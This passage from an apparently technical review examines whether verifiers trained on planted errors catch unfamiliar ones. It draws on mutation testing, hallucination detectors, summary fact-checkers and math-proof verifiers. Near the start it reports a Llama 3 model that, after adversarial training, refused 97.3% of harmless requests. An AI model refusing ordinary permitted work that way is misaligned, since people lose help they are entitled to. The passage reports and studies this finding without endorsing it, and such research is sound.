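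Le and colleagues then used the same kind of adversary without any examples of harm. They trained a Llama 3 model to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with statements expressing malice, while the adversary disturbed its activations. On six collections of harmful requests, the model's error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Training on reversed statements left the model less robust against most attacks than training on the originals did, so the statements' content mattered as well as the disturbance. The improvement looks like transfer to harms that nobody had listed, but part of it may be caution, because the trained model also refused 97.3% of harmless requests written to look harmful. A verifier improved this way might catch unfamiliar errors mainly by flagging anything that looked unusual.

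## Planted faults and real faults in software testing

If training on planted errors transfers to other kinds of error, it matters much less which errors a perturber can generate. Software testers have relied on similar transfer since the 1970s. They plant small faults in a program to measure how good its tests are, and hope that tests that catch the planted faults will also catch real bugs. The evidence mostly supports this, with a sizeable group of exceptions. But a test suite finds errors in a different way from a trained verifier, which limits what developers of verifiers can conclude from this evidence.

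### How mutation testing works

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small mechanical change, such as a different comparison operator or a deleted line. The tool then runs the program's tests on each mutant. A test catches a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the altered copy. The tests' *mutation score* is the share of mutants they catch. The tool corresponds to the perturber, and the test suite to the verifier.

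*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on the method, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Changing `<` to `>` makes the function return the larger number. A test that expects 1 for the inputs 1 and 2 catches this mutant, which returns 2. Another mutant removes the `if` line, so the function always returns `b`. A test with the inputs 2 and 1 misses it because `b` is the right answer, so the suite also needs a test with the smaller number first.

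In code that compares two numbers and returns one of them, changing `<` to `<=` makes a difference only when the numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer, so no test can catch this mutant. BugLab had the same problem when it counted harmless edits as bugs.

### The two hypotheses behind the method

Few real bugs are as simple as a changed operator, so testers need a reason to think that catching mutants is useful. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed the *coupling effect*, which is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. The accompanying *competent programmer hypothesis* is that competent programmers write programs that are correct or nearly correct.

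*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states both ideas precisely, in terms of a program and the set of all programs close to it. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, either the program is correct or another program in the set is. Under the coupling effect, tests that distinguish the program from its mutants also distinguish it from every other program in the set that behaves differently. If both hold and the program passes such tests, it must be correct. Otherwise, the correct program would be another one in the set, and at least one test would have shown the difference.

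A made-up example shows how the first hypothesis can fail. A program has to pay out an amount in as few coins as possible, and it always takes the largest coin that fits. This works with euro coins, but with coins of 1, 3 and 4 cents, it pays 6 cents as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. Every line does what the programmer intended, and no small edit repairs the program because it needs a different method. Tests with euro coins could catch practically every mutant of this program without revealing the flaw.

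### Why catching simple faults might be enough

Budd and colleagues describe a statistics program that counts how many values fall into each interval of a range. Because of a bug, it uses the range's upper limit as the number of intervals. One mutant, in a different part of the program, compares a value with 1 instead of with a variable. To catch that mutant, a tester needs an input whose upper limit is below 1. On such an input, the buggy program tries to use a list position that doesn't exist, so the tester finds the bug while trying to catch an unrelated mutant.

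Budd and colleagues prove that this always works for some very simple kinds of program, such as decision tables. A decision table is a list of rules that give an action for each combination of conditions. A rule can require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. A mutant makes one rule depend on a condition it previously ignored. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, there are at most 400 mutants, so 400 tests are enough to catch every mutant that can be caught, although there are about a million possible inputs.

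Suppose another table with the same conditions and actions passes all these tests. Wherever a rule in the original table ignores a condition, the tests include one case in which the condition is true and one in which it is false, both with the same action. The matching rule in the other table must then ignore the condition too. (If the two versions behave the same on every input, the difference doesn't matter.) So each rule in the other table covers at least the inputs that the matching original rule covers. The original rules cover every input and the other table's rules can't overlap, so the two tables behave identically.

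The proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions, so that the result identifies which rule applied. It fails without this assumption. Budd and colleagues give two tables that agree on eight tests but treat another input differently, even though those tests catch every mutant of one of the tables.

For ordinary programs, the argument is only probabilistic. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017) consider a program with two faulty parts, the second of which works on the output of the first. Suppose a test catches the first fault when it occurs alone. With both faults present, the test misses them only if the second part turns the wrong intermediate value into the right final one. If the second part can return *n* different values and all faulty versions of it are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/*n*. That is one half for a part that returns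 yes or no, but negligible for one that can return any whole number in a large range.

Real faults are not equally likely, so Gopinath and colleagues also checked the result on 25 software projects. They undid past changes in pairs and estimated that over 99% of the tests that caught the separate faults also caught the combination. The theory leaves out faults that can't be separated. For example, two small changes to a line that swaps two variables can together cancel the swap, which is a different fault from either change alone.

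Earlier, Offutt's *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* (1992) had tested the coupling effect on mutants with several changes. Gopinath and colleagues report that in such experiments, tests that caught all the single changes also caught up to 99% of the double and triple ones. Random edits rarely produce an error with several parts, and these results make that less worrying. But they cover only combinations of faults that the tests already catch one by one. The coin program's flaw is not a combination of smaller faults, so the results offer no reassurance about errors like it.

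Budd and colleagues also ran a "beat the system" experiment. An expert who knew about 25 bugs in 11 programs tried to write tests that caught every mutant but none of the bugs. This was impossible for 20 of the bugs. The five exceptions included a missing path through a program and a missing part of a condition. Budd and colleagues expected that other kinds of mutant would catch many of these five. They had already added one kind after noticing that programmers confused two types of loop. The list of mutants can therefore grow with experience, but only after somebody finds an error of the new kind.

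### The test on 357 real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. Developers who fix a bug usually add or strengthen a test to expose it. The researchers compared the tests with and without that change, and called a bug *coupled* to the mutants if the change also let the tests catch at least one mutant they had missed before.

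| Result | Bugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | 73.4% |
| Would need a stronger version of an existing change | 25 | 7.0% |
| Would need a new kind of change | 7 | 2.0% |
| No suitable kind of change | 63 | 17.6% |

The 32 bugs in the middle rows reveal gaps that somebody could fill. Six of them were swapped arguments, which BugLab's perturber did plant.

Of the 63 bugs in the last row, 37 came from a wrong algorithm, as in the coin program. Seven came from surplus code, which a tool could imitate only by generating new code to add. Another program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This can fail because the product of two large whole numbers, such as 65,536 and 65,536, can be too big for the space the computer reserves for it and come out as zero. One program called a function that returns a percentage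 when it needed the cumulative percentage. A tool could imitate this by swapping every function for every other, but that would produce too many mutants to manage.

Coupled bugs don't have to look like mutants. In the earlier paper *Mutations* (2014), Gopinath, Jensen and Groce found that a typical bug involves three or four tokens and seldom matches any of the usual mechanical changes. Coverage, in the sense used in the miss-rate formula, is therefore low, yet tests that catch mutants also catch many bugs the mutants don't cover. This is stronger evidence of transfer than most experiments with trained verifiers provide.

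The 73% figure is still generous. Someone trying to catch the same mutant might write a different test that misses the real bug. A test that runs previously untested code is also likely to catch some mutants there, whatever the bug was. Among improved tests that ran new lines, 94% caught additional mutants, compared with 59% of those that did not.

Just and colleagues also compared thousands of automatically generated test suites in pairs, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 bugs, suites that exposed the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than suites that missed it. For bugs that were not coupled to any mutant, the correlation was negligible or even negative, so developers could not use a higher score on planted faults to judge whether a suite would expose those bugs.

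In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad (2023) set a stricter standard. They planted 32,002 mutants in the lines that developers had changed to fix 144 bugs. A mutant counted as strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons as the real bug. About 10% of the mutants met this standard, and about half of the bugs had at least one such mutant. This result qualifies the earlier one but doesn't contradict it, because a mutant can be useful without imitating a bug so closely.

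Older studies disagreed. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche concluded that mutants resemble real faults but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla later used a different tool on the same faults and found only a weak correlation. Both results were based on 38 real faults in one program of about 6,000 lines.

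Evidence from practice is more favourable. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google, where a tool that makes only five kinds of change shows programmers uncaught mutants during code review. Programmers wrote more tests for files in which they had seen more mutants, and these tests also caught mutants that the tool generated later. The study also found evidence that the tool would have pointed to gaps in the tests before past high-priority bugs were introduced.

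People found all of these bugs, and Just and colleagues included only those they could reproduce with a test. The studies therefore can't show how mutation testing performs on bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Mutants written by language models

Language models can plant some of the faults that mechanical rules can't. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that looks up real bugs in similar code before planting a fault. In one example, it finds a bug in which a programmer confused rows with columns, then changes a call to `getRowCount` in another program to `getColumnCount`. This fault resembles the percentage bug that Just and colleagues thought too impractical to imitate. A model can plant this kind of fault because it can predict which functions a programmer might confuse.

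SMART draws on 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, and its developers trained its models on 13,760 mutants known to be coupled to real bugs. They tested it on 1,991 bugs from other Java programs. For 92.6% of these, the tests that exposed the real bug also caught SMART's mutants. An earlier method that gives the model a fixed set of example bugs reached 57.9%, and one that relies on instructions alone reached 32.0%. These figures are not comparable with the 73% from 2014, which counted only mutants that the other tests had missed.

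With SMART, models of about 7 billion parameters sometimes matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o. Good examples seem to have mattered more than model size, as they did when Choi and colleagues used reference bugs to keep planted bugs realistic. SMART also divides the code into smaller pieces, so the examples may not explain the whole gain. Its examples, like a project's history, include only bugs that people have noticed.

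Another approach makes the model look for weaknesses in a particular test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model receives a programming problem, a correct solution and a set of tests, and has to write a faulty solution that passes those tests. A larger set of tests then checks that the fault is real. Most earlier methods didn't show the model the tests, so it couldn't target faults they would miss. Showing it the tests brings mutation testing closer to co-training, but the perturber is guaranteed credit only for faults that the larger set catches.

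### What carries over to trained verifiers

A test detects an error by its effect on the program's output. If a test expects two coins for 6 cents, a program that returns three fails, whether the cause is a deleted line, a wrong algorithm or a new kind of mistake. A verifier that only reads the program has to notice the cause or work out the effect without running the code. Practice on deleted lines may not teach it to do either when the algorithm is wrong.

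Test suites also aren't trained on mutants. Programmers write each test using what they know about the program's purpose, and the test checks the program's output for a given input, however the program produced it. A trained verifier may learn a much narrower check. In the Berkeley sudoku experiment, a few lines of code that applied the rules would have caught every invalid move, but the model trained on planted errors missed most natural ones.

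Training can also make a verifier worse at catching faults it already caught, as CriticGPT's omissions suggest, whereas adding a test cannot make the existing tests worse. For these reasons, the coupling effect shows that transfer is possible when work is checked by tests, but gives little reason to expect it from training a verifier.

The comparison is closer for verifiers that run code. A reviewer such as GPT-5-Codex can write and run a test that shows the effect of a bug even if it overlooked the cause. Training on planted faults could reward it for choosing inputs that expose bugs, a skill that plausibly applies to many kinds of bug. Self-play SWE-RL already borrows from mutation testing when it checks that every altered file contributes to a bug.

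Judging test suites and training verifiers may also require different kinds of realism. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* points out that many attempts to plant realistic faults judge them by appearance, such as the number of tokens changed, even though a test suite responds only to behaviour. Appearance also matters for a verifier that reads code, so a mutant that makes the right tests fail may be excellent for judging a test suite but too conspicuous to train a verifier.

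It is less clear whether the competent programmer hypothesis holds for language models. They make some of the same errors as programmers. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models complete code in places where programmers had previously made mistakes, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. The models are now old, and testing them in those places made such matches more likely. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work that found ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from those in human code.

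A new pattern can still be a small slip, which would leave the hypothesis intact, but conceptual errors threaten it more. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* traces some logic bugs to a misunderstanding of what the code is for. A model can then write a consistent program for the wrong task, and no small change would correct it. Ahmed and colleagues (2021) found support for the hypothesis when they rebuilt real bugs written by human programmers from chains of small changes, though the usual changes lacked some important types.

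Budd and colleagues call programs that are not close to a correct one "pathological", and their argument does not cover them. A test might still catch such a program if somebody knows the right result for an input that makes it fail. If the person or model writing the tests shares the misunderstanding that caused the fault, the expected result will be wrong too, and the faulty program will pass.

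## Detectors tested on unfamiliar errors and on newer models

Premise 3 says that a verifier reliably finds only the kinds of error it trained on. One way to test this is to leave one error family out of the training and see whether the detector still finds it. Another is to test the detector on work by models newer or stronger than those that produced its training data. The second test is closer to the original worry, but its results are harder to interpret because newer models differ in more than their errors.

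### Leaving out one family

ACTA is a program that grades short answers in medical exams. It looks for the most similar answer that a person has already graded and copies its mark. Students who don't know a diagnosis could exploit this by copying words from the question, summarising the case, or listing several diagnoses in the hope that one is right. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, generated 15,814 fake answers of these kinds. They retrained the grader on all three strategies or on only two, and measured how many fake answers it accepted:

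| Strategy | Before training | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summarising the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Mixing right and wrong diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

When either summaries or mixed answers were left out of training, the grader still got over 90% of the improvement on them that it got from training on all three strategies, but when copied words were left out, it did not improve on them at all. The grader still marked real answers accurately, so it had not just started rejecting everything.

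A summary reuses many of the question's words, so a grader trained on copied words has already seen something similar. The grader also had only about 1,150 fake answers to learn from without the 14,657 that used copied words, which may partly explain why it did no better on that strategy.

Detectors of bad chatbot replies show a sharper contrast between kinds of error. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had language models plant three kinds of bad reply in three collections of conversations: nonsensical replies, irrelevant replies, and replies that confused one person or thing with another. Leaving nonsensical replies out of the training lowered the detectors' F1 score on such replies by at most 0.004. For irrelevant replies, the drop was at most 0.024. For confusions, the score fell from 0.93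 to 0.75 in one collection and from 0.86 to 0.45 in another, where a language model given only a prompt scored 0.67.

Nonsensical and irrelevant replies both fail to fit the conversation, so training a detector on one kind helps it detect the other. By contrast, a reply that recommends a suitable film but names the wrong director does fit the conversation. Using several language models to plant the errors, without increasing the amount of data, raised the lowest score from 0.45 to 0.76. The detectors had apparently learned some patterns specific to the model that planted their errors, and using several models made those patterns less useful.

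Training on varied errors also seems to help. In *SynClaimEval* (2025), models that check claims against long documents generally did better after training on several types of planted error than after training only on claims the document could not confirm.

Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar families of errors can mislead, because one family may be harder. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) describes a system that prepares AI agents for a job in which they must stop when a case contains an error. It sorts its test cases by whether the training data included the same class of error, a closely related class, or neither. The agents' success varied widely between these groups, but so did the success of models without this training. The grading and chatbot studies avoid this problem by testing on the same family of errors with and without that family in the training data.

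### From planted errors to people's own

A long enough list of errors might cover most families of error. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a hierarchy of 265 categories of false claims in reviews of scientific papers, such as misreporting a result or complaining that a comparison is missing when the paper contains it. A language model planted such claims in human-written reviews, and the researchers trained detectors on the resulting reviews.

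Lin and colleagues then tested the detectors on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 false claims. The best detector found all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, which implies roughly 250 false alarms. This is good evidence that training on planted errors can prepare a detector for natural ones, but 20 is a small sample. A detector that finds 86% of such errors would find all 20 about 5% of the time. They also caution that natural errors may involve more complex failures of reasoning than a local edit can imitate.

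*HalluGen* (2025) reports a similar test for programs that restore degraded images and sometimes invent details. A detector trained on planted details rated a faulty image as more suspect than a sound one 91% of the time when the planted details contradicted the original measurement, and 77% of the time when they were consistent with it. On real restorations, the figure was 73%. The real errors were only slightly harder to detect than the more difficult planted ones, so they may not have been a new kind of error.

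### Summarisers that outgrew their detectors

Researchers who study automatic summaries had to deal with newer models years ago. In 2019 Kryściński and colleagues proposed simple rules for planting factual errors and used them to train a detector called FactCC. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) uses similar rules to change a name, number, date or pronoun in a correct summary. It alters 30% of the summaries, because an earlier study had found factual errors in about that share of real ones. Matching the rate doesn't ensure that the planted errors are of the same kinds as real ones.

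In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that simple planted errors did not reflect the ones models made on XSum, a collection of news articles with heavily reworded summaries. Detectors learned more from real errors that people had marked in detail.

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues collected labeled summaries from nine datasets and grouped them by the generation of the model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The newest were BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are now very old too. On CNN/DM, a collection whose summaries stay close to the articles' wording, nine detectors were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate on summaries from the newest generation than on those from the oldest. QAFactEval's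 accuracy fell from 80.3% to 61.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

Most of the labelled CNN/DM summaries came from the oldest models, so a new detector could raise its overall score by catching errors that newer summarisers no longer made. Results on XSum were mixed, and QAFactEval did better on the newest generation of models than on the oldest.

A gap in the training errors can't explain the whole decline on CNN/DM. Four of the nine detectors were ChatGPT prompts with no special training on any family of factual errors, and their average accuracy still fell from 71% to 55%. Badly chosen thresholds probably don't explain the decline of the other five, because Tang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each generation. On DeltaBench, however, a different threshold could have caught some of the errors that the co-trained verifier missed.

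### Three reasons for a falling score

A detector may do worse on a newer model's work because the model makes new kinds of errors, because it makes subtler errors of familiar kinds, or because its text is longer or written differently. The imagination ceiling mainly concerns new kinds of errors. A perturber could address subtler errors by planting harder examples of the kinds it already knows, and developers could address differences in length or style by planting errors in text that resembles the new model's.

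If a newer model makes familiar errors in different proportions, a detector may find a smaller share of them, which can look as if the model makes new families of error. Suppose a detector finds 90% of wrong numbers and 40% of wrong inferences. If 80% of an older model's errors are wrong numbers and the rest are wrong inferences, the detector finds 80% of that model's errors overall. If a newer model makes equal numbers of each, the detector finds only 65%.

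In Tang and colleagues' results, about half of the errors in the CNN/DM summaries introduced information that was not in the article, and this share fell only slightly from one generation of models to the next. The detectors' accuracy fell much more, so subtler errors are a likelier explanation than new kinds of error. This is only a rough check, because the categories were so broad that new kinds of error could have gone unnoticed. The categories were also unreliable, since two datasets covering the same XSum summaries gave very different proportions of each type.

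To isolate the effect of writing style, researchers can keep the error families the same and change the model that plants them. When Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues did this, their detectors' average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.85, about as much as when they left a family out of the training. Lin and colleagues ran the same test on reviews of scientific papers and found a drop of only 0.01–0.02. Their drop may be smaller because their perturber altered individual sentences in human-written reviews, while the perturbers in Xie and Aggarwal's chatbot study wrote entire replies. Neither test isolates style perfectly, since one model may plant subtler errors than another.

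### Frontier models' errors in mathematics

*Hard2Verify* directly tests verifiers on stronger models' natural errors. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours checking 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for competition problems. The verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, which contains solutions by weaker models, but only 37.3 on the new solutions. Weaker verifiers failed mostly by accepting nearly every step.

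The verifier had learned from ordinary model-written solutions, not from planted errors, although its failure looks like the one that the ceiling predicts. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also finds that the longest Olympiad solution in ProcessBench is only about as long as a typical one in *Hard2Verify*. *Hard2Verify* has many more open-ended problems, and it counts a step as wrong if the solution does not justify it sufficiently or if it builds on an earlier mistake. The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 therefore can't show how much each of these three differences between the tests contributed.

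Verifiers have since improved at finding these errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a new method and an ordinary one both found around 90% of the errors in *Hard2Verify*. The new method did much better only on a harder collection with longer proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. A model asked to check each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. A system that checked each step separately rejected all ten but failed to confirm three valid proofs.

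Verifiers still have trouble with more advanced problems. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when it also had to give a sound reason that matched the experts' analysis. The researchers deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier's repeated judgements disagreed, so these figures would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Stronger models have also come out since.

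In the same study, the mix of errors differed with the model's ability. When GPT-5.5 failed to prove something, 44% of its errors were strategic, such as misreading the problem or pursuing the wrong goal, and 28% were faults in the reasoning. For the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B, 27% were strategic and 46% were faults in the reasoning. Both models' errors mostly fit the same four broad families, so a verifier trained on the weaker model's errors would have seen strategic mistakes, though in smaller proportion. The stronger model could still make new kinds of mistake within those families.

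Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 proofs with expert labels, so the errors in its training data were natural ones. To get more correct examples, they had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, which is the reverse of planting errors. On 94 proofs held out of training, the verifier's balanced F1 score was 79.1 with a single check per proof, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The score rose to 82.1 when the verifier accepted a proof only if it passed all eight of eight separate checks.

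Evidence from other sciences has similar limits. *FindTheFlaws* includes flaws that experts wrote into solutions to graduate-level science questions and flaws that occurred naturally in models' answers to medical questions. If a verifier does better on one set than the other, the reason could as easily be the subject as the way the flaws arose.

### Learning to check

The best argument that training will transfer is that a verifier may learn to check reasoning rather than memorize types of error. To check a step, it only needs to know what would make the step right, not every way the step could go wrong. In the coat example, a verifier could check at each line which price the percentage applies to and whether the number follows. It would then catch the discount on the wrong price even if it had trained only on multiplication errors. The coupling effect in software testing has a similar basis,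 since tests check results rather than causes.

On this view, a verifier is limited mainly by its understanding of the subject, and much less by the range of errors the perturber can produce. Some results on mathematical proofs fit this. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models better at proving theorems were generally also better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78 across 11 models). *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that specialised prompts raised smaller models' accuracy as verifiers by up to 9.1%, enough for Qwen3.5-35B to match Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models already had much of the mathematical ability they needed but did not use it reliably. If planted errors mainly teach a model to use such ability, a fairly narrow range of errors could be enough.

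The most relevant training result comes from Chi and Wang, who trained a verifier on planted errors in logic and tested it on natural errors in mathematics. After 5,000 examples, its F1 score rose from 3.8 to 18.0 on school problems but fell from 5.3 to 4.1 on Olympiad problems. After 20,000 examples, the Olympiad score was 18.6. None of the training examples were mathematical derivations, so a list of familiar mathematical mistakes can't explain the gain. CriticGPT's useful reports on answers that were not code also suggest that detectors can find errors unlike those they were trained on. But even Chi and Wang's improved scores are low, so this is weak evidence.

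There is also evidence against the idea. The Berkeley model trained on planted sudoku errors missed most natural ones, even though the rules of sudoku are much easier to apply than the rules of a proof. The chatbot detectors that were trained on nonsense, but never on confused names or facts, did not learn to check names or facts.

For a better test, researchers would train several copies of one verifier on planted errors, leaving a different family of errors out of each copy's training. They would then test every copy, along with an untrained one, on natural errors by a model stronger than the perturber. If the verifiers had learned to check, each copy would find errors of its missing family almost as often as the other copies did, at the same rate of false alarms, and would explain them correctly. Adding more families to the training would also soon stop helping. If the verifiers had learned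 only a list of error families, each added family would mostly improve detection of that family.

Researchers could also isolate the effect of the writing by redoing older models' faulty solutions in the newer model's style and at its usual length, keeping the errors unchanged. If the verifiers then missed errors they had previously caught, the cause would be the change in writing rather than the limited range of errors the perturber can produce.
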